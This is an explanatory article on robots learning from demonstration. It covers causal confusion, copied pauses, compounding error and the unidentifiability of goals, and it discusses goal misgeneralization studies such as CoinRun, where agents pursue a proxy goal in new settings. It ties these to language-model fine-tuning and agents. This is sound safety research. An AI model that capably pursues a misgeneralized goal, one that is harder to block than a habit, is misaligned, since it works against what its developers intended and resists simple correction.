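# How robots taught by demonstration learn the wrong goals, and whether the remedies work for general AI agents

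## Teaching by demonstration, and what counts as a learned goal

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a way of programming a robot by example. A person performs the task, often by moving the robot's arm through it, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the recorded motion. This rule, which roboticists call a policy, maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The teacher is the person, or sometimes the program, that supplies the examples, and the learner is the policy.

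Suppose a teacher shows a robot arm how to move a cup from the kitchen counter to a shelf, and in every demonstration a bowl stands just to the left of the cup. The trained policy fetches the cup every time. Then someone moves the bowl to the far end of the counter, and the arm reaches for the empty space beside the bowl. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly the same case, with a coffee machine in place of the shelf. It found that a policy trained with existing methods could come to rely on the bowl, and the robot then failed to make coffee once the bowl was gone.

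Such a robot may not have learned a goal at all, even a wrong one. A system with a wrong goal would keep working toward it when circumstances changed, and nothing so far suggests that the arm would do this. Settling the question requires looking at what the teacher's recordings contain and what training does with them.

### What the teacher hands over

People teach robots by demonstration because the alternatives are difficult or risky. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), points out that a reward function is hard to write down, that an optimizer may exploit it in ways nobody wanted, and that letting a robot explore by trial and error can be expensive or dangerous.

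Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024), in *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing*, compare the main ways to teach a robot by demonstration. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's arm through the task by hand while its joint sensors record the motion. This needs no equipment beyond the robot and suits intricate movements, but a heavy arm is tiring to push and the physical contact adds noise to the recording. In teleoperation, the person steers the arm remotely, for instance with a joystick. This takes more hardware and some practice, but because nobody is touching the arm, its force sensors can reliably record its contact with objects. A third method is to film a person doing the task with their own hands and use software to translate the hand movements into gripper movements. This is the easiest method to use on a large scale,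 but it works poorly for complicated tasks.

Whichever method the teacher uses, the algorithm receives something like a long table, with one row per instant. In the experiments of *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026), a person moves a "leader" arm and a "follower" arm copies it. Thirty times a second, the system stores an image from each of two cameras and the joint states of both arms, so a twenty-second demonstration yields 600 rows. The action part of a row can be just seven numbers, as in the simulations of Dai and colleagues, where six give the gripper's linear and angular velocity and one gives whether it opens or closes. No column records the teacher's reason for the movement, and the images show the bowl as prominently as the cup.

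### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to turn this table into a policy is behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning: predict the teacher's action from the observation. Write oᵢ for the observation in row i, aᵢ for the action the teacher took there, N for the number of rows, and π(a | o; θ) for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters θ gives to action a after observing o. Training looks for the θ that minimizes

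L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

For each row, the loss penalizes the policy for giving low probability to what the teacher did. If the policy outputs one motion plus random noise of a fixed size, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the squared distance between its motion and the teacher's.

The loss measures only agreement with the teacher on the recorded rows, not whether the cup reached the shelf. The rules "go to the cup" and "go to the place just right of the bowl" produce the same motion on every row of the kitchen data, so they have the same loss, and more recordings of the same scene will never change that. Which rule the network learns depends on its architecture, its random starting point and which feature is easier to extract from the images.

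Supervised fine-tuning of a language model, in which developers train the model to reproduce example responses, is the same operation. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The teacher is whoever wrote the response, and the loss is the formula above with one row per token. For a language-model agent, which works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, the text so far also includes whatever the tools returned, and a demonstration is the transcript of a finished job. Unlike many robot policies, which start with little or no skill, a language model already has a great deal from earlier training on text when fine-tuning begins.

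Cloning has a further weakness that would remain even if the bowl had never been on the counter. Every row of the table comes from a situation the teacher reached, but once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine what the cameras pick up next. A slightly misaligned grasp leaves the cup at an angle that no demonstration contains, so the next action is partly a guess, which can lead to a situation even less like the demonstrations. This mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the learner meets when it acts for itself is called covariate shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a low error on the recordings does not guarantee success on the task. Methods such as DAgger therefore ask the teacher for labels in the situations the learner reached.

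### Malfunctions, misplaced habits and wrong goals

Failures that look alike in a table of success rates can be worrying for quite different reasons, so it helps to sort them into three levels.

The lowest level is a malfunction, or incompetent behavior. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes before reaching the bowl it should pick up. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or began closing too early, so the researchers examine the policy's internal activity to find out. Either way, the robot achieves nothing, and nobody would say it was pursuing a goal.

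The next level up is a misplaced habit, which is a competent routine triggered by the wrong cue. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that must pull a book from a shelf with either a horizontal or a vertical motion, depending on whether another book lies on top. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each occurred more often with one background color, and white went with the horizontal pull. In tests against a white background, the robot performed the pull well but at the wrong times. The method traced these failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and the policy reached 84% success after the data was rebalanced. On present evidence, the arm that reaches beside the bowl also has a misplaced habit. Researchers use the term causal confusion for reliance on something that accompanies the teacher's action but doesn't cause it.

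A wrong goal is an unintended outcome that the policy finds another way to reach when something blocks it. If a box is placed between the arm and the spot beside the bowl, and the arm pushes into the box or stops, it had learned a habit. If the arm goes around the box, and on another day lifts a tray off the spot to reach it, "goal" starts to be the right word. The distinction matters for safety because a habit is fairly easy to defeat by changing the cue or blocking the motion, while a policy that finds another route is harder to block.

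Some robots have goals in this sense by design. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the demonstrations to infer a cost function, which a motion planner then minimizes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) models the teacher as choosing a motion with probability proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the motion's cost under a candidate cost function and β is how closely the teacher's behavior follows that candidate. If the designers left out what the teacher cares about, such as keeping the cup close to the table, every candidate is wrong, and the planner will competently route the arm around new obstacles while pursuing the wrong objective. As a safeguard, the paper's method estimates β along with the cost. A low β for every candidate suggests that none of them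 explains the teacher's behavior. A cloned policy, which copies actions, has no explicit cost function to check, so evidence about its goals has to come from its behavior or its internal activity.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The best-known evidence that training can produce a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, the level ends after 1,000 steps, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

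In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random accessible places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still as able to get past the obstacles as before. The agent had learned by reinforcement, not from demonstrations. It tried actions, and the algorithm strengthened those that led to reward. It had no teacher to misread, and the reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level.

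Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and more randomization helped further. The original 100,000 levels had varied in almost everything except the coin's position, the one variation that would have distinguished the two goals.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, since an agent that survives longer will run into more coins by accident. In one level, the trained agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind the agent.

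Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, the agent still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the intended reward, so it earns low reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible. Their definition assumes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't easily apply to a robot that learned only by copying.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop that assumption. They consider a model capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. They consider its behavior consistent with a goal if the behavior can be viewed as performing that task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model could do the intended task in a new setting, but its behavior is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. The model need not represent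 that goal internally or have anything like a desire for it. One of their agents had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and incurred penalties, even though its observations included them. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a malfunction rather than goal misgeneralization.

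This broader definition also covers behavior that looks more like habit. Shah and colleagues gave a language model demonstrations in its prompt, in the form of ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" They describe its misgeneralized goal as questioning the user at least once before answering. But they did not test whether the model would seek an answer some other way if it was blocked from asking, so "misplaced habit" seems the safer description.

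### Testing whether a policy has a goal

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test, which compares two explanations of a path τ that the policy took. One explanation treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d, a fixed rule from observations to actions with no aim behind it:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R), summed over reward functions

B(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d), summed over devices

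If reward is low in the new conditions and A(τ) exceeds B(τ) on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. They tried this test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for paths that ran straight to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route. The test therefore works when every possible goal can be listed. In larger environments the sums become intractable, as they acknowledge, and it is hard to say which goals should count as likely beforehand.

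In practice, changing the environment is more informative. To find out whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies for the coin, which is a reason to be cautious about describing a network as having a single goal.

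By the obstacle criterion, a companion experiment is more convincing than CoinRun, where running right and jumping over things is close to a reflex. In the companion experiment, the agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese appeared elsewhere in new mazes, the agent still went to the corner. A fixed sequence of movements would not have reached the corner reliably, because the walls differ in every maze and the route often starts by heading away from it.

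Later work has applied such tests to robots that learned from demonstrations. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moves the target object in simulated tabletop tasks, much as the CoinRun study moved the coin, and concludes that shortcuts tied to the instruction override what the robot's cameras show. Ahmed and colleagues instead identify features inside the policy that correlate with decisions such as "arm moves down next" and force them on while the robot runs. In one robot model, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. This is good evidence that the policy acts through those features, but they concern the next movement, and a goal in the demanding sense would have to persist while the movements changed.

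There is some reason to expect cloned robots to learn habits more often than goals. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a stand-in that tracks the intended objective in training but not later. Demonstrations contain many stand-ins, such as the bowl. Robust skills are scarcer, because a few dozen recordings from one kitchen counter do little to teach an arm how to get around a box. Reinforcement learning also strengthens any detour that ends in reward, while behavior cloning strengthens only what the teacher did, so a cloned policy has to get its detours from the demonstrations or from earlier training. The argument weakens as robot models train on larger and more varied datasets, and it is much weaker for language models, which already have broad skills before fine-tuning.

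## What a physical demonstration records and what it leaves out

A kinesthetic demonstration begins when someone switches the arm into gravity compensation. In this mode, the motors support only the arm's own weight, so the arm stays where it is left and moves when a person pushes it. The teacher holds the arm near the gripper, guides it to the cup, presses a button to close the gripper, carries the cup to the shelf and presses a button again to release it. Sensors measure the angle of every joint many times a second. As Barekatain and colleagues explain, software can use a geometric model of the arm to turn these angles into the gripper's position and orientation. If the software keeps only those, it discards the posture of the rest of the arm. An arm with seven joints can hold a cup in the same place with its elbow high or low.

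This recording has no action column yet. The motors were only supporting the arm, so the robot issued no commands that a policy could copy. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, recover the commands by putting the objects back and having the robot replay the motion. At each instant t, the action is the distance between where the teacher had the gripper and where the gripper is during the replay:

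aₜ = pₜ(demonstration) − pₜ(replay)

The replay also provides images without the teacher in them. While the teacher guides the arm, their hand and forearm are often in view, and a policy trained on those images could learn to depend on a hand that won't be there later.

The "teacher's action" in a kinesthetic dataset is a reconstruction. It works well when the arm moves through empty space, but much less well when the arm has to press on something. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to push down the top of a sanitizer dispenser. The recording held the gripper's path but not how hard the teacher had pushed, and the first replay failed. The researchers had no force sensor, so they ran a second replay and added movement to the commands to make up for the error in the first. This dispensed the sanitizer, but the motion was jerky. They then trained policies on 100 demonstrations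 per task and teaching method. Kinesthetic data produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but it did worse than teleoperation on the sanitizer task.

Torque sensors in the joints don't solve this, because while a person guides the arm, the sensors measure the person's push along with the object's resistance.

### Information that only the teacher has

Force is one thing the teacher may sense but the learner can't. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), Chi, Feng and colleagues had an experienced operator steer two robot arms to turn the crank of a hand-held egg beater. Without a sense of touch, the operator failed all ten attempts, five times because the robot pulled the crank handle off. With controllers that passed contact forces back to the operator's hands, the same person succeeded in all ten. A policy trained on 210 demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20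 trials. Its inputs were camera images and the desired and actual positions and gripper widths of the arms. The gap between desired and actual position gives some indication of force, but it is a poor substitute for what the operator felt.

The general problem is easy to write down. Let o be what the learner observes and z something only the teacher knows. The teacher's action depends on both, but the table contains only o, so even a perfect clone learns an average over the possible values of z:

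π(a | o) = Σ P(z | o) π_teacher(a | o, z), summed over z

Suppose a teacher sorts milk cartons by weight, putting full ones in the fridge and empty ones in the bin, but the policy receives only camera images, in which all cartons look alike. If 70% of the cartons in the demonstrations were full, the policy that best imitates the teacher puts any carton in the fridge with probability 0.7. More demonstrations will make its estimate of that probability more precise, but the robot will still throw away about 30% of the full cartons.

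A demonstration also leaves out the teacher's reasons, even when the learner can see everything relevant. In an experiment in *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), participants had to touch a measurement point with a probe, and in one version a door blocked the point. The camera captures the door, and the recording contains whatever the teacher did to get past it. But nothing in the recording links that movement to the measurement point, so "deal with the door when it is in the way" and "deal with the door whenever it is there" fit the recording equally well.

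### Replaying recordings without any learning

Vanc and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to compare ways of teaching a robot. Eight people aged 24 to 40, five of whom had never guided a robot by hand, taught a robot arm three tasks on a board of small components. The tasks were to drop a peg into a bowl, to touch a point with a probe and then drop the probe into a bowl, and to wrap a cable at least twice around a fixture. The researchers varied the layout to make seven versions in all. Each participant demonstrated every version in three ways, by guiding the arm by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures, which produced 168 demonstrations. Each recording contained the robot's pose, the state of the gripper and the camera images.

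The researchers had the robot replay the demonstrations rather than training a policy on them. The robot replayed each one in the layout for which the participant had recorded it, usually at least three times, for a total of more than 600 replays. The researchers judged about 4% of the demonstrations unsafe and counted them as failures.

| Successful replays | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
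| Guiding the arm by hand | 88.0% | 83.0% | 58.1% |
| Joystick | 99.2% | 80.3% | 53.1% |
| Hand gestures | 92.7% | 72.2% | 48.8% |

The joystick was best for the peg task, which mostly requires moving straight down. Guiding by hand was best for the other two tasks and much faster. A cable demonstration took about 24 seconds by hand and more than a minute with either of the other methods. The extra time went into slow alignment and corrections, which became part of the recording. Demonstrations with a lot of hesitation or repeated turning of the gripper were less likely to replay successfully.

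Most failures were manipulation errors, such as a slipping grasp, a misaligned probe or too few loops of cable, and not signs that anyone had misunderstood the task. This is good evidence against treating every robot failure as a wrong goal. A replayed recording has no goal, right or wrong, and yet between 12% and 42% of the hand-guided replays failed, depending on the task. If a policy trained on such recordings wrapped the cable 58% of the time, nobody would need a theory about its objectives to explain the other 42%. It would make sense to replay the recordings first. (A policy can also do better than a replay, since it can react to what the cameras show.)

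In some demonstrations, the participant left out the final step of dropping the probe into the bowl. A policy trained on many of these might finish the measurement and keep holding the probe. This could look like an unwanted goal, even though the robot would only be copying the omission.

### Policies that copy the teacher's pauses

People rarely start moving the instant a recording begins. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested how this delay affects trained policies. One operator steered a small, cheap arm through 225 demonstrations of putting a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. The recordings opened with a median of 2.8 seconds in which nothing moved. Cowling used them to train a Diffusion Policy, which generates a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. In 110 test episodes, the arm never started in 106 and succeeded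 in 3. After Cowling cut the idle openings from the same recordings and trained again, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes and succeeded in 49.

The motors were working properly. The policy's commands stayed close to the starting pose, and the arm followed them.

Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed models on different days and with partly different random seeds, but a new control model trained on the untrimmed recordings and tested alongside the trimmed models still froze in 9 of 10 episodes. Two other untrimmed models, retrained with a slightly different procedure, froze in only 8 of 20. SmolVLA, a model pretrained on other robots' data, froze in 94 of 200 episodes after training on the untrimmed recordings, while two other policies trained on the same recordings, ACT and π0.5, never froze in 610 episodes. Results varied even among SmolVLA models that were trained on the same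 200 demonstrations and differed only in the randomness of training, which froze in anywhere from 0 to 8 of 10 episodes. The recordings made it possible for a policy to learn to freeze, but whether it did depended on other factors.

A policy can easily absorb the pauses in a demonstration. Suppose the arm waits for k frames and then leaves at speed v. The teacher moves because enough time has passed, but the observations don't include elapsed time and look the same throughout. The training data then contain k examples in which the right action is to stay still and one identical-looking example in which it is to move. The single output that minimizes the squared error is the average, v/(k + 1). A pause of 2.8 seconds at 30 frames per second gives k = 84, so the policy would command about 1.2% of the proper speed. If it instead chose the most common action, it would never move.

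*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT partly to deal with this kind of problem. ACT predicts a chunk of future actions at once, so a long enough chunk includes the moment when the teacher starts moving. In Cowling's experiment, ACT's chunks covered 3.3 seconds, longer than the typical idle opening, while Diffusion Policy's and SmolVLA's covered about 1.6 seconds. Chunk length alone doesn't explain the results, however, because π0.5 always started even though it also predicts only 50 steps. Pauses are also not the main reason chunking helps in general. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that teachers do pause noticeably at decision points, but that how strongly their actions depend on the past barely predicts how much chunking improves the policy.

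Deleting every pause isn't safe, because some pauses are part of the task. Chi and colleagues had a robot ladle tomato sauce onto pizza dough, which requires holding the ladle still while the thick sauce flows in. An older type of policy scooped the sauce and then failed to lift the ladle in 15 of 20 trials. The researchers suspect that its memory was too short to tell the dipping phase from the lifting phase. The same type of policy got stuck in 8 of 20 trials of pushing a T-shaped block into place. The researchers had left the pauses in that training data too, and they blame the failures partly on this and partly on the ambiguous transition between the task's two stages.

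Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, measured the trade-off between reducing idling and completing the task on nine simulated two-arm tasks, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations for each. Idling occurred in 84.9% of failed episodes. Filtering small movements out of the training data and having the robot carry out longer sequences of actions between observations cut this to 3.5%, but often lowered the success rate, probably because people make small movements where a task is delicate. Pauses in the demonstrations are not the only cause of idling. On a real connector-insertion task, 90% of failures involved idling even though the training data came from a simulated expert and contained no pauses.

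Their remedy is also a rough test of whether the idling is a goal. When the policy stalls, the remedy nudges the arms back toward the starting position and lets the policy continue. This raised success by an average of 4.4 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 points on the real task. A policy with the goal of staying still would presumably have stopped again, so the pauses look like habits or places where the policy gets stuck.

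Less is known about subtler habits. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected demonstrations from six operators and grouped them in pairs by skill. With 100 demonstrations from each pair, plain behavior cloning put a can in its bin 83.3% of the time after learning from the best pair and 56.7% after learning from the worst. It fitted a square nut onto a rod 58.7% and 22.0% of the time, respectively. A policy with memory of recent steps closed most of the gap on the can (99.3% against 92.0%) but not on the nut (66.0% against 39.3%). The worse operators also took longer, but the study did not measure which of their mannerisms the policies had copied.

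The same study shows that plain cloning can't distinguish successful demonstrations from failed ones. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, tossing the can out of the bin. Cloning copies both because nothing in its loss marks the toss as a mistake, and its success rate was 64.0%. Labeling the demonstrations as successes or failures didn't reliably help. Two reinforcement-learning methods that used the labels reached 44.7% and 6.0%, and the best method tested reached 75.3%.

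### Two goals that fit every recording

Suppose the demonstrations were perfect, with no pauses, no missing forces and no mistakes. They would still leave the goal open.

Imagine a counter 100 cm long. The teacher guides the arm from one end to the other with a full cup, and a laptop lies in the middle. Each time, the cup swings out 20 cm to the side of the laptop, which makes the path about 108 cm long. Here are two goals the teacher might have, each written as a cost to minimize:

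- Goal A: path length, plus 50 if the cup passes over the laptop.
- Goal B: path length, plus 50 if the cup passes over the middle of the counter.

For simplicity, assume the only routes are the straight one and the detour. Under both goals, the straight route has a penalty of 150 and the detour 108, so the demonstrator would take the detour every time under either goal. Suppose someone then moves the laptop 20 cm to the side, into the path of the detour. Under goal A, the penalties become 100 for the straight route and 158 for the detour, so a planner goes straight. Under goal B, they are still 150 and 108, so the planner takes the detour and carries a full cup over the laptop.

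As with the bowl, more recordings of the original layout would not help. Bobu and colleagues proposed a safeguard that treats a low β as a sign that no candidate goal explains the teacher. It would give no warning here, because both goals explain the teacher well. The probability of the detour is 1/(1 + e^(−42β)) under either goal, which is close to 1 for any sizable β.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that this is unavoidable. Take a world with finitely many states, and label the actions so that the teacher's choice in each state is a₁. Let Pₐ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under action a, R the list of rewards for each state, and γ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The teacher's behavior is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

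(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The product of the inverse matrix and R is the long-run value of each state if the teacher carries on as before. The condition therefore requires the teacher's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. R = 0 always satisfies it, since every behavior is optimal when all rewards are zero. If two reward functions satisfy it, so does their sum. This is the favorable case, in which the algorithm knows what the teacher would do in every state, whereas a real dataset covers only a few states.

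People also make mistakes, so even more goals could fit the recordings. Goal C is to minimize path length alone, and it fits all the recordings if the teacher has an old habit of swinging wide. A planner that adopted it would "correct" the teacher by carrying the cup straight over the laptop in the original layout. Bobu and colleagues' model would reject this explanation fairly quickly, because under goal C it gives the detour a probability of at most one half, and ten detours in a row a probability of at most about 0.1%. But the model assumes that a teacher's errors are random and become rarer the further they fall short of the goal, whereas a habit is a systematic error.

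Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behavior alone can never reveal an agent's preferences. They treat behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. The same behavior could come from a perfectly rational planner with one reward, a perfectly perverse planner with the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards altogether. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the true pair, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. The formula e^(−βC) has the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both β and C leaves every probability unchanged, so the data can't show whether the teacher wants to minimize C and does it well, or wants to maximize C and reliably does the opposite.

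This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because people infer each other's goals all the time by assuming that others are roughly sensible and want roughly familiar things. Designers can build in similar assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they have to. In the example of the counter, assuming a sensible teacher and recording one demonstration with the laptop moved is enough to distinguish A from B.

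It is hard to know beforehand that the laptop's position should be varied, and human demonstrations tend not to vary it by accident. Park and Levine (2026) hypothesize in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that human demonstrations are very narrowly distributed. Li and colleagues found that kinesthetic demonstrations had more consistent actions than teleoperated ones in tasks without strong contact, but covered fewer situations. More consistent demonstrations are easier to copy, but they are also compatible with more goals.

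A cloned policy only copies the detour, so it doesn't choose between goals A, B and C. If someone moves the laptop, the policy may well carry the cup over it, just as a robot pursuing goal B would. Blocking the detour, as in the earlier test with the box, would help to tell the two apart.

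## How small copying errors grow over a task

Recording one demonstration with the laptop moved would show which goal the teacher had, but any trained policy would still differ a little from its teacher. Over a long task, covariate shift can make the policy's small mistakes grow. Roboticists call this compounding error.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives an example from a racing game. A person drove around a track while the computer saved screenshots and steering angles, and a linear model then learned to predict the angle from the screenshot. The model fitted the recordings well and did almost as well on held-out recordings, so overfitting was not the problem. But it failed three or four times per lap when it drove, and extra data did not fix this. The person had rarely been near the edge of the road, so once the model steered slightly wrong, the screen showed a view that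 was rare in the recordings, and the model's next steering angle was likely to be worse.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost from 0 (no problem) to 1 (complete failure). Let εₜ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the teacher at step t, in the situations the teacher reaches at that step. Let ε be the average of εₜ over the task, which is roughly what a developer measures by testing a policy on recordings it wasn't trained on. The argument has four steps.

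1. Start the learner and the teacher in the same situation, with the same luck. They stay together for as long as they choose the same actions, so the probability that the learner makes its first mistake at step t is at most εₜ.
2. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.
3. After the first mistake, ε gives no information about the learner, because it describes only the teacher's situations. In the worst case, every later step costs 1. The learner's expected extra cost at step t, compared with the teacher's, is then at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.
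4. Add this up over all T steps. ε₁ appears T times, ε₂ appears T − 1 times, and so on. No term appears more than T times, and the terms sum to Tε, so

extra cost ≤ T · Tε = T²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that no better bound holds in general. They cite a problem in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εT)J + T²ε, where J is the teacher's cost. A learner would incur this cost if it made all its mistakes on the first step, with probability εT, and then failed on every step.

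Now suppose the learner has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps and never recovers from the first one. It is still on track after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of lost steps is

Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 99(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

If each mistake affects only the step where it occurs, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Both learners would get the same score on the teacher's recordings.

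| Error per step | Steps | Lost steps, no recovery | Lost steps, instant recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |

At a 1% error rate the bound is useless, since a 100-step task can't lose more than 100 steps anyway. The bound is more informative when errors are rarer. At 0.1%, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss if the robot does not recover from its errors.

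Mistakes can also partly cancel out. In a sequence-prediction problem that Ross and colleagues mention, the learner predicts each item from the one before. The previous item is always correct in training, but afterwards it is the learner's own guess. With a 1% error rate and 100 items, their formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes. This is fewer than 37 because a second mistake can return the learner to the correct sequence.

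Most robot tasks fall between the two extremes. A robot can't undo knocking over a full cup, but it can usually try again if its gripper stops a centimeter short. Bagnell therefore suggests treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long the effects of one mistake last, which may be much shorter than the whole task. DAgger can make the growth linear instead of quadratic if the teacher can recover easily from the learner's mistakes. For discrete actions, training with the log loss given earlier can sometimes remove the horizon penalty altogether.

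### When actions are continuous

The quadratic bound counts each action as either right or wrong. This makes sense for a keystroke or a word, but a robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, and a learner will almost never match the teacher's exactly.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that more data doesn't solve this. From n examples, a learner can estimate a well-behaved function to within about 1/n and still have an expected error rate ε of 100% if only exact matches count. The bound is then T², which is more than the largest possible total loss on the task. For continuous actions, it is more useful to measure how far the learner drifts from the teacher's path and how fast that distance grows.

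In a stable system, one might expect the distance to stay small. Let x be the state of the system, such as the arm's position and speed, and u the action. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability. If two runs start from states x₁ and x′₁ and receive actions uₖ and u′ₖ, then

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, summed over k from 1 to t

where C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. The effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. If C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a 10 cm nudge shrinks to about 1.2 cm after 20 steps. If every action is off by at most δ, the state is never off by more than δ/(1 − ρ), or 10δ, no matter how long the task lasts. A robot that replayed a slightly inaccurate recording in such a system would stay close to the intended path.

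A cloned policy reacts to what it observes, however, so a displacement changes its next action, which can enlarge the displacement. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which this happens even though the system is stable, both by itself and under the teacher's control. The teacher is smooth and deterministic, and a learner can reach a small error εₙ in the teacher's situations by training on n demonstrations. But suppose the learned policy is also smooth and deterministic and depends only on the current state. Then on at least one task in the family, its expected cost when it acts for itself is at least a constant times

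min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's actions can change with the state. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The result doesn't depend on how the algorithm uses the demonstrations. It applies to behavior cloning and also to inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the algorithm can't try out actions in the system.

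### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof relies on two systems that the learner can't tell apart. In a simplified version, the state has two coordinates, position along a line and sideways displacement from it. After at most one step, every demonstration is on the line, where the two systems behave identically and so do their teachers. Off the line, each teacher's correction shrinks the displacement in its own system but would make it grow in the other.

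The learner also has to react to sideways displacement in some way. Because its policy is smooth, its sideways correction for a small displacement x is roughly ax for some number a. With one choice of the paper's parameters, the displacement one step later is

- (1.25 + a)x in system 1
- (−0.94 + a)x in system 2

The displacement shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.06 and 1.94, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise is a ≈ −0.16, which makes the displacement grow by about 9% per step in either system. An error of 1 mm would become almost 9 cm after 50 steps.

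Both systems would settle without any control, so a policy that did nothing would be safe. In system 1, a sideways displacement shifts the position along the line, which pushes the system back. On the line, the teacher's actions cancel that push. A learner that copies those actions also cancels the push, so it has to make the sideways correction itself, which no demonstration shows. The initial displacement arises because some demonstrations start in a separate region, where the teacher follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate.

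This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that cloned policies usually fail this way. The result also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to actions. A learner that knew this could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Engineers often have a good model of their robot arm, but are less likely to have a good model of the cups, cables and doors it will touch.

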